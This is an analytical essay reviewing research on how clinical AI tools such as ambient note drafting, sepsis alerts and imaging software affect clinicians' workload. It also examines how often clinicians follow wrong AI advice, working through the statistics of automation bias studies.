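Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. They included only studies that measured mental workload or burnout with an established questionnaire, such as the NASA-TLX. Thirteen of the studies tested "ambient" tools, which listen to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the note. Three tested decision support, three tested imaging software, one tested a language model that drafts replies to patients' messages, and one tested a phone app meant to relieve burnout in nurses.

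Tools that drafted notes tended to lower workload, while alerts and imaging software gave mixed results. Gong and colleagues think the type of checking may explain this difference. A physician reads and edits a drafted note, but has to verify an alert against the facts while deciding what to do. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated instrument. The NASA-TLX measures the workload of a whole task, so if a physician's score falls after the hospital introduces drafted notes, checking a draft may take less effort than writing a note, or the physician may hardly be checking at all.

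### From writing notes to checking them

Physicians could save a lot of time on writing. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which US physicians spent 49.2% of their office day on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. The physicians then spent another hour or two on the records each evening.

The best evidence that drafted notes help comes from two randomised trials. In the larger one, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians to one of two ambient tools, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Workload ratings on a four-item version of the NASA-TLX fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Only Nabla significantly reduced the time physicians spent on notes, by 9.5%. DAX Copilot therefore seems to have made the work feel easier without greatly reducing the time it took.

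Other studies found similar results. Among 100 clinicians at Sutter Health in California, documentation time fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. Documentation still took about 85% as long as before, but the clinicians presumably spent more of that time reading and correcting text and less of it writing. They rated the work as less demanding, less rushed and less effortful.

Checking this kind of draft is fairly easy because the physician has just had the conversation. If the draft records that the woman with the new hip has no pain at rest, her physician probably remembers whether she said so. A draft based on old records is harder to check. Suppose a language model writes her discharge summary and includes the fact that an antibiotic was stopped on the fourth day, but not the reason. Her physician may have to search the notes to find out whether she developed a rash or her blood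 cultures came back negative. The next physician to treat her needs to know which, since a rash might mean she should never have the drug again. Writing the summary from scratch would have required the same search. This may be why the three physicians in an earlier example, who had to verify AI-drafted reports on chronic disease, saved no time overall.

A large drop in workload can also mean that clinicians are checking less. In a simulation by Bracken and colleagues, seven junior doctors finished a progress note in 27 seconds with an ambient tool, compared with 128 seconds without it, and rated their frustration 79% lower. At the reading speed of 240 words a minute used earlier, 27 seconds is enough to read about 108 words. Some progress notes are that short, but if these were longer, part of the saving came from not reading them in full. Neither of the two randomised trials measured whether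 the finished notes were accurate, and how hard physicians find the work doesn't show whether they catch errors in drafts.

Gong and colleagues combined results from only two or three studies for each outcome. Ratings of effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations, a large change, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 2.16. Ratings of mental demand fell by the same amount, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07. Both results come from the same two studies. With so few studies, the cautious statistical method that Gong and colleagues chose produces ranges about 6.5 times as wide as the conventional method would. The two studies' results also differed more for mental demand than for effort. It is therefore unclear whether the tools affect mental demand.

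The odds of burnout fell by about half on average. But Gong and colleagues estimate that in a new hospital the odds could fall by 94% or nearly quadruple, so a hospital can't count on the average result.

The review also presents all its combined results as evidence about ambient tools, but one of the three studies behind its figure for work exhaustion tested GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages. Its summary rates the evidence that ambient tools reduce mental workload as moderate certainty, but its detailed table gives that rating only to the evidence that they reduce effort. The table rates the evidence on time pressure as low certainty and the evidence on mental demand as very low certainty.

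Most of the clinicians were also volunteers who adopted the tools early. The largest study enrolled 1,430 physicians and other practitioners, but its most striking result, a fall in burnout from 50.6% to 29.4%, comes from 265 people at one hospital group who answered both surveys. Anyone who found the tool a nuisance may have stopped using it or ignored the second survey. Most of the evidence comes from two commercial products, and Sutter Health is an investor in the one it tested.

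### The sepsis alert that added work

The clearest increase in workload followed the introduction of a sepsis alert in a children's emergency department. Gong and colleagues report that the average NASA-TLX score in a study of 40 clinicians and nurses rose from 43 to 57, which exceeds the 10-point difference they treat as the smallest that matters in practice. The increase was not extreme, however. *Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a median score of 50.6 for medical tasks, with a spread of 39 to 61, so the staff went from a little below a typical medical workload to a little above it.

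Gong and colleagues attribute the increase to alert fatigue and the burden of verification. Both are plausible, but a score for the whole task can't show how many of the 14 points came from checking rather than, say, extra meetings or a busier winter.

The extra work may have helped some children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an alert, possibly the same one, at two emergency departments in a large children's health system. When a box appeared on the nurse's screen, staff called a "huddle", a short team meeting about the child. After the departments started using the alert, children with sepsis got their first antibiotic after an average of 102 minutes instead of 112, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They got their first rapid infusion of fluid almost 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30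 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

Sepsis is so rare in children that even a very good model produces mostly false alarms. In those two departments, about one visit in 300 involved sepsis. The models in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) estimate a child's chance of developing sepsis within 48 hours. Their AUROC was above 0.92, better than most of the adult results for Epic's model. But when researchers set the threshold low enough to catch most cases, the models identified one child who would develop sepsis for every 45 to 68 evaluations, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026). If an evaluation took five minutes, staff would spend about four to six hours for each such child.

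One way to limit that work is to have a nurse do a quick check before anyone else gets involved. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where nurses were supposed to fill out a short screening form after each alert, and only a high score was supposed to lead to a huddle. In the first group of patients, nurses completed 503 forms after 895 alerts and reported concern about sepsis on 40 of them. In the second group, they completed 532 forms after 925 alerts and reported concern on 12.

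The forms spared the rest of the team hundreds of huddles. However, the nurses filled in about 13 forms for each concern in the first group and 44 in the second, and they completed no form for more than 40% of the alerts. They may have been too busy, or may have seen at a glance that the child was fine. Of the 92 nurses who answered a survey, 72% agreed that the huddles benefited patients, but only 45% thought the process as a whole had changed anyone's care.

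Designers can also make an alert less disruptive, although that doesn't guarantee that it helps patients. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a randomised trial, in four children's emergency departments, of an alert for children likely to go into shock. Members of the research team said in an interview for CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* that they designed the alert to minimise alert fatigue and that clinicians found it an unobtrusive safety net. The alert did not change outcomes overall. The hospitals had already been working to improve sepsis care for ten years, which may have left little for an alert to add.

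### Decision support in simulations

Two of the three decision-support studies in Gong and colleagues' review, both using simulated patients, had more encouraging results. Sanderson and colleagues tested software that guides a massive transfusion, in which staff rapidly replace the blood of a patient who is bleeding heavily. The 44 physicians and nurses rated their workload at 57.1 with the software and 64.5 with a paper protocol. The difference of 7.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than the ten points that Gong and colleagues consider meaningful.

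The other simulation tested PedsGuide, a mobile tool that takes clinicians through guidelines for treating children. The review reports its results inconsistently. In the results table, mental demand among 32 physicians is 6.34 with PedsGuide and 11.8 without it, and the stated conclusion is that a well-designed tool can halve mental demand. But according to the discussion, the tool improved adherence to guidelines without lowering mental workload. The transfusion study is safer to rely on until someone resolves this contradiction.

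Participants in these simulations presumably already knew they had a decision to make. Someone treating a bleeding patient has to work out what to give next, with or without software, and a screen that shows the next step saves them looking it up. The participants also had no false alarms to deal with and no other patients waiting. A sepsis alert, by contrast, often raises a question that nobody was asking about that patient. The simulations are therefore good evidence that software can make a known task easier, but they don't show that alerts make clinicians' work easier.

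Gong and colleagues rate the evidence on decision support as very low certainty, the lowest of their four grades. Workload fell in one setting and rose in another, the tools had little in common, and the three studies were small. The review also describes all three as observational, although participants in the two simulations worked under both conditions in random order, which is a stronger design. Correcting that would not strengthen the evidence much, because the only study of an alert in real use was a before-and-after comparison with 40 people.

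### Longer readings of suspicious scans

The imaging evidence in the review is even thinner. One study of radiology trainees reported lower workload but gave no figures. Another asked 12 residents in Zambia to rate their work with AI on a scale of their own and had no comparison group. The remaining study, from Germany, examined software that marks possible prostate cancer on MRI scans.

In *Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2023) observed radiologists in one department reading 50 scans before the detection software was introduced and 41 afterwards. The average time for the whole process rose from 17.0 to 18.8 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. For scans that looked highly suspicious, however, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. The radiologists reported no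 change in workload or stress.

Gong and colleagues' table gives the increase to 23.1 minutes without saying that it applies only to suspicious scans. It also attaches a p-value of 0.51 to the workload ratings, but in the original that figure is for the overall time. The original therefore gives less reason to think that the software slowed everyone down, though the increase on suspicious scans still needs explaining. The radiologists probably took longer on those scans because they had to decide whether they agreed with each mark. Seven extra minutes might be worthwhile for a patient who probably has cancer, but much less so if the radiologist had already seen everything the software marked.

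Other prostate software has saved time. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* reports an experiment in which 16 radiologists read the same scans with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI, their median time per scan fell from 423 to 185 seconds, and the share of significant cancers they found rose from 40% to 59%. But the scans were old, so accepting a wrong mark would harm nobody, and the radiologists had less reason to check the marks carefully. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports a 32% reduction in radiology workload across 1,978 examinations in ordinary care, which suggests that the German result depends partly on the product and how the department used it.

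### Work that software replaces and work that it adds

The difference between these tools seems to depend mostly on whether the software takes over something that the clinician would otherwise have to do.

| Tool | Work it can replace | Checking it adds | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient note-writing | Writing the note | Comparing a draft with a recent conversation | Generally lower |
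| Transfusion software, simulated | Following a paper protocol | Confirming the suggested step | 64.5 without it, 57.1 with it |
| Children's sepsis alert | Little, if staff already watch for sepsis | Assessing each flagged child | 43 before, 57 after |
| German prostate MRI software | Little, if the radiologist still reads the whole scan | Accepting or rejecting each mark | No change found |

Whether checking adds to a physician's workload depends on how much other work it replaces. As a rough example, suppose a physician would take six minutes to write each of 15 notes, but four minutes to check a software draft of each. The drafts save half an hour, even though the physician spends an hour checking them. If the same physician gets 15 alerts and spends one minute on each, the alerts add 15 minutes, unless they replace some other search for sick patients.

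This explanation fits the emergency team nurses described earlier, because automated alerts replaced some of their work searching records. The same alert might be extra work for a ward physician who examined the patient an hour ago. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), a junior doctor in Australia also described an alert that would save searching. The doctor said that doctors would appreciate a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because they spend so much of the day looking for results.

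Clinicians' workload also depends on when the software shows its result. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes two ways English pathologists used AI. In the first, the pathologist made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's result and reviewed the case again if necessary. This added a step to every case and changed the diagnosis or cancer grade of 21 out of 386 patients. For five patients, or about one in 77, the change might have affected treatment.

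In the second, the pathologist saw the AI's result while reading the biopsy. At one hospital, biopsy results arrived 30.1 hours sooner on average than without AI. Very little of the time saved can have been the pathologist's own. Cases needed fewer additional laboratory stains, each of which can add a wait. Showing the AI's result first probably saves the most work, but the pathologist doesn't form an independent opinion before seeing it and so may be more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

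### Less than five seconds per alert

Sepsis alerts are only a small part of what appears on a physician's screen. Many others warn about drug interactions, allergies or missing orders. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a count of 53,106 interruptive alerts a month for inpatients at one large academic health system. An interruptive alert is a box that the clinician has to answer or close before continuing. The researchers who counted them estimated that they took up about 71 hours of clinicians' effort a month:

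71 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 53,106 alerts ≈ 4.8 seconds per alert

Nobody can review a patient's history in 4.8 seconds, but that is an average, and clinicians could have checked a few alerts carefully. If they closed 99% of the alerts in two seconds each, they would have had nearly five minutes for each of the other 531. The estimate may also leave out any reading they did after closing the box. Still, full review cannot have been the usual response. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take about 8,850 hours a month, the working time of some 55 full-time physicians. Even one minute per alert would take 885 hours, the working time of five to six physicians.

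Most of these alerts would not need a ten-minute review. Clinicians don't have to read old discharge summaries to answer a reminder to order antiseptic wipes, and even supporters of full review would presumably limit it to alerts about serious illness. The number of alerts still matters for sepsis because the same person answers both drug warnings and sepsis alerts, and alert fatigue from the drug warnings may carry over.

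Khan and Schnipper also cite research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. A member of the information systems staff at their hospital in Boston told them that an alert is "a really good" one if clinicians accept it even 20% of the time.

Their interviews help explain why hospitals keep such alerts. One committee member said colleagues responsible for patient safety thought too many alerts were better than too few. Another said those colleagues did not trust clinicians to do the right thing without an interruption, and feared a citation from the body that accredits US hospitals. The people who ask for a new alert often don't receive it, so the extra work falls on someone else. Staff also admitted they had fallen behind in reviewing old alerts for removal.

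The clinicians found some drug warnings useful and were willing to put up with false alarms about serious conditions, including sepsis. But they rarely found the sepsis alerts accurate or learned anything new from them. One said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another wanted the software to stop issuing sepsis alerts about a patient's low blood pressure or fast pulse once a physician had recorded that it was normal for that person. This would have spared the man with leukaemia and his physician a repeat alert about his usual white-cell count.

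Only 15 of the people interviewed were clinicians who received the alerts. The researchers emailed about 444 of these clinicians, got four positive replies, and found the other 11 through colleagues. People with strong opinions about pop-up alerts were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

Clinicians may not know about or use alert features meant to save them work. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 80 trainee physicians knew about their hospital's sepsis alert, but only nine had used the "sepsis advisor" linked to it. Twenty-three of the 80 did not know they could open the advisor from the alert, and 36 did not know they could suppress the alert. Some of them were presumably closing the same alert repeatedly when they could have suppressed it.

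Some clinicians told Khan and Schnipper that the best alerts had the recommended order ready to sign, because when an alert only points out a problem, they have to go back through several screens to correct it. Intensive care staff interviewed by Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026), in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, also wanted new AI tools to keep clicking and record-keeping to a minimum. A ready-made order saves clicks, but it also makes accepting a wrong alert quicker than checking it, so a few extra clicks might be worth keeping for an antibiotic.

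### What override counts miss

Hospitals can easily count overrides, and many researchers treat a high override rate or a very fast response as a sign of alert fatigue. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals and concluded that these signs can be misleading. Some doctors did not notice alerts at all, especially small icons that did not interrupt them. Others recognised an alert from its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest. A third group read their alerts and attributed the fatigue to the effort of working out what each one meant and how to respond.

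An override count can entirely miss the work of deciphering alerts. If a doctor spends two minutes deciphering an alert and then accepts it, it is recorded as a success, even though it took far more attention than one a colleague dismissed in a second. Several doctors said that alerts they could recognise and dismiss at once did not fatigue them, and that some of these were still useful as quick reminders.

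An override count also doesn't show whether the alert was right. Like the quick clicks at the University of Pennsylvania, it doesn't show whether the clinician already knew the patient. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as counting their responses.

The more senior doctors said they suffered less from alert fatigue than they used to, because they now knew which alerts mattered and needed less effort to answer them. Many of the doctors had assumed that senior colleagues suffered more. One recalled often ignoring advice as a new doctor without really understanding why. After missing something important, some doctors read alerts more carefully, but they went back to clicking through them as months passed without another mistake.

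The doctors also said that alert fatigue varied with the type of shift and the time of day, and that they were more likely to dismiss alerts when they were emotionally drained. Twenty interviews cannot show how much checking declines between the first hour of a shift and the last. There is a hint of a decline at the hospitals using TREWS, where clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct sepsis alert in the evening or at night. But fewer staff work at night and they often don't know the patients, so tiredness may not be the main reason. A better test would compare the same physicians early and late in shifts that start at different times.

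If attention does vary over the day, hospitals could move some alerts to better times. One of the Boston clinicians suggested sending them in the afternoon, when ward staff write their notes, and another wanted to deal with them in a batch. Either approach would suit a reminder about an outdated allergy list. A sepsis alert at 3 a.m. can't wait until the afternoon, so the most a hospital can do for the physician on duty is make sure few other alerts arrive that night.

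## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

An overloaded clinician may accept a wrong alert or close a correct one without reading it. Published estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong advice range from about 5% to 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count.

### Two ways to count

Researchers can give some clinicians wrong advice and others no advice, then compare how often each group gets the answer wrong. They can also record each clinician's answers before and after the advice and count how many change from right to wrong. They call such a change a negative consultation.

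Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong advice overstates automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake without the advice. If software suggests pneumonia for a patient who has a blood clot in the lung, a physician who diagnoses pneumonia may have ignored the software and reached the same wrong diagnosis from the patient's cough and fever.

Suppose software advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 200 of them. Without the software, physicians would misdiagnose 80 of those 200. After seeing the wrong advice, they misdiagnose the same 80 and another 30 they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

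| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after wrong advice | 110 ÷ 200 | 55% |
| Increase in the risk of a wrong answer | 110 ÷ 80 | 38% higher |
| Reversals, as a share of first answers that were right despite wrong advice to come | 30 ÷ 120 | 25% |
| Reversals, as a share of cases with wrong advice | 30 ÷ 200 | 15% |
| Reversals, as a share of all cases | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3% |

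All five results describe the same physicians and the same 30 extra mistakes, but the last one, 3%, also depends on how often the software is wrong. If the software were wrong about 400 patients instead of 200, that figure would double to 6% even though the physicians behaved as before. Published rates of negative consultation are usually calculated this way, which is one reason they look low.

A count of how often physicians reverse their first answer after seeing advice can include changes that the software did not cause, because some people change their minds on a second look without any advice. Committing to an answer first may also make a physician less willing to abandon it. A comparison between groups avoids both problems, but only if the comparison group worked without advice. In some of the best-known experiments, that group received correct advice instead.

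### Early estimates

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, and combined the results of four medical studies that compared wrong advice with no advice. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 cases with no advice (42%). After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a plausible range of 11% to 44%.

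Three of the four studies tested computer readings of electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. In one, 17 of 56 trainee physicians who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw the trace alone. The fourth study compared how well nurses spotted drug errors when working from computer-generated or handwritten orders, which is only loosely a test of advice. Goddard also describes all four as finding a drop in accuracy, so the estimate may leave out comparisons that found no drop.

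Four other studies in the review counted negative consultations, which made up 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the lowest rate, physicians also changed wrong diagnoses to right ones in 12% of cases after using the software, so it helped them overall. The 11% figure comes from a study of physicians who looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves. Some of their errors may have come from misreading a correct source rather than from trusting a machine.

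Goddard then ran an experiment with 26 British general practitioners. Each chose prescriptions for 20 invented patients, first alone and then with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. After seeing the advice, the GPs changed a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases and a wrong one to a right one in 13.1%, which raised their accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%.

The 5.2% is less reassuring than it sounds. The advice was wrong in about 156 cases, and the GPs' first answer was presumably right in about half of those, or 79. If all the harmful changes followed wrong advice, the GPs gave up about a third of their right answers when the software contradicted them:

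27 ÷ 79 ≈ 34%

By the same reasoning, when the GP was wrong and the advice was right, the GP switched in about 68 of 181 cases, or 38%. The GPs therefore seem to have followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. They benefited mainly because the software was right more often than wrong.

### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had prepared. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

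Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those are falls of 60 and 37 percentage points from the radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions, as Inside Precision Medicine reported, not from their accuracy when working alone. The suggestions clearly had a powerful influence on the radiologists, but the experiment can't show how much of that influence was harmful. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time without help, correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones removed 40. If they would have been right only 45% of the time, correct suggestions added 35 points and wrong ones removed 25.

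Radiologists may also make omission errors, missing a cancer because the software has not marked it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. They also looked at these images less thoroughly, and their eyes paused less often and for less time. Cancers that software misses may also be harder for people to see, which could explain some of the fall. The eye movements are still good evidence of the weak form of automation bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence.

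### Explanations that reveal a fault

Unlike the mammography experiment, an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured how accurate clinicians were without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working properly, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

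Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built models that were deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. If a hospital's software produced a mixture of both kinds of prediction, clinicians would break even only when about 80% were of the better kind:

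11.3 ÷ (11.3 + 2.9) ≈ 80%

Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, a coloured map over the chest X-ray marking the areas that had most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the map highlighted bones, which lose density as people get older. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction. But the explanations did not restore the lost accuracy. They seemed to help only with the sound model, where the gain was 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 without.

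The Michigan result suggests that showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA wants, is not enough. A coloured map is a rather poor explanation, though, because clinicians have to work out what the colours mean before they can judge the model's reasoning. A sentence saying that the prediction rested mostly on the patient's age might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

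### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians working in Pakistan. All had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model, and were free to ignore the recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

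Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. After adjustment, the gaps widened to 14 percentage points for the average score and 18 for the leading diagnosis.

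These averages understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were still unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on the others:

(84.9 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 73.3

The same calculation for the leading diagnosis also gives about 62%, down from 90.5%. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so they were not obviously rushed, and they were not required to look at the recommendations.

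In the trial, physicians still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the gap, as with the mammograms, combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice.

Letting people practice with a system that sometimes fails may be more useful than telling them that it can fail. Goddard cites a 2008 experiment in which people who experienced rare automation failures during training were more likely to check the system's advice afterwards.

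### Pathologists and tumour cells

Many clinical judgements are estimates rather than right-or-wrong diagnoses, so advice can shift them by degrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists make this estimate before genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

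The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from a right first estimate to a wrong one, and in 29 an expert followed it from a wrong first estimate to a right one. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

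Both results are possible because the experts were roughly averaging their own estimates with the AI's. In the researchers' statistical model, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would end up at about 29%:

(0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40) ÷ (0.55 + 0.44) ≈ 29%

If the true figure is 22%, the expert has gone from right to wrong without accepting the AI's answer. But averaging two independent estimates is usually sensible. It will sometimes move a right answer across the threshold, so a negative consultation is not always a mistake in reasoning.

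The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals either. An expert who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later without AI. No group repeated the task without it, so the experiment can't show how many of the reversals would have happened anyway.

There were 19 reversals in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. But the overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. That is plausible, but the errors varied widely and there were only 19 in each group, so chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

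There is firmer evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). But a timer on each image does not closely imitate a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

### Suggestions that physicians could not see

When a physician and a machine make the same mistake, it is hard to tell whether one influenced the other. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to separate influence from coincidence. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's health service held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but a computer decided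 at random whether the physician could see them. The researchers therefore knew what the assistant would have told the physician even when the physician couldn't see its suggestions.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. Most of the agreement was therefore coincidental, presumably because difficult cases misled the physician and the assistant in the same way. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 3-point reduction to a 37-point increase, so the true effect could be large or zero.

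Assuming the main suggestion was right in all the other consultations, physicians who saw it gave the same diagnosis in 73 of 89 (82%), compared with 47 of 73 (64%) for those who did not see it, a difference of 18 points. Like Goddard's GPs, these physicians seem to have moved towards the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

Physicians still did better with the assistant, because it was right more often than not. They included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant, up from 62% without it. Most of the gain came in the hardest cases. Accuracy fell by about eight percentage points in the easiest quarter of cases, although this comes from an exploratory analysis that could be misleading. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

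The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and the physicians could not use reference books or websites in either condition. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### Physicians who discount AI

Not every clinician gives a machine's output too much weight. In Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, 372 Danish primary care physicians each estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection in six invented patients, before and after seeing a test result. The researchers told some physicians that the result came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical history, and others that it came from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they used routinely.

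Both tests had the same stated accuracy, detecting 80% of infections and giving a correct negative result to 60% of patients without one. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection (80 ÷ 40), and a negative result should cut them to a third (20 ÷ 60). A physician who starts with a 50% estimate of the probability of infection should move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one.

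Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Of those with the AI tool, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% for the dipstick.

Whether physicians ignored the AI had little to do with their age or the quality of their prescribing, but ignoring it was more common in clinics that used less technology. Those who ignored it tended to mention general scepticism or not knowing how it reached its result. Nobody mentioned liability, which is a little surprising given how much others worry about lawsuits, but the patients were fictional, so the physicians faced no risk of being sued.

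Physicians who did use the AI result responded about correctly when it was positive but too weakly when it was negative, as if both results were equally informative. In the example above, such a physician would lower a 50% estimate to 33% after a negative result, instead of to 25%. As a result, physicians prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Many also counted the same evidence twice. When the researchers told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, they changed their estimates almost as much as if the two results had been independent. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI had also double-counted evidence.

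This is strong evidence that distrust of AI also has drawbacks. But the tool was imaginary, and the physicians, who had used dipsticks for years, may have reasonably doubted that a new product would be as accurate as described. The researchers also assigned results at random to patients with no true diagnosis, so the experiment measures how much weight physicians give to advice, not how often wrong advice misleads them.

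A trial with real patients also found no sign that physicians adopted AI assessments wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent an average of 15 seconds on each report.

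Tao and colleagues trained a computer program to tell specialists' notes about patients with a chatbot report from their notes about patients without one. The program did little better than guessing, which Tao and colleagues call compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

This is good evidence that the specialists did not paste in the chatbot's text, but much weaker evidence that its reports had no influence on their decisions. The specialists' diagnosis agreed with the chatbot's in 67% of cases and disagreed in no more than about 6%, and the rest had nothing to compare. When there was a diagnosis to compare, the two agreed more than nine times out of ten. That could be because the chatbot was usually right, because specialists followed it, or both. If a specialist wrote "gastritis" because the report suggested it, the note would look like any other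 note about gastritis.

Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions, which suggests that they considered them. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial cannot show how specialists would have responded to an incorrect report.

### Experience

Experienced clinicians generally rely less on automated advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the least experienced, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Among the pathology experts, who were grouped into four bands of experience, reliance fell by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 with each higher band. An expert with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five.

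Clinicians who rely less on advice are not necessarily better at spotting bad advice. In Goddard's study, less experienced GPs changed their prescriptions more often but did not have a higher rate of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may also neglect accurate predictions.

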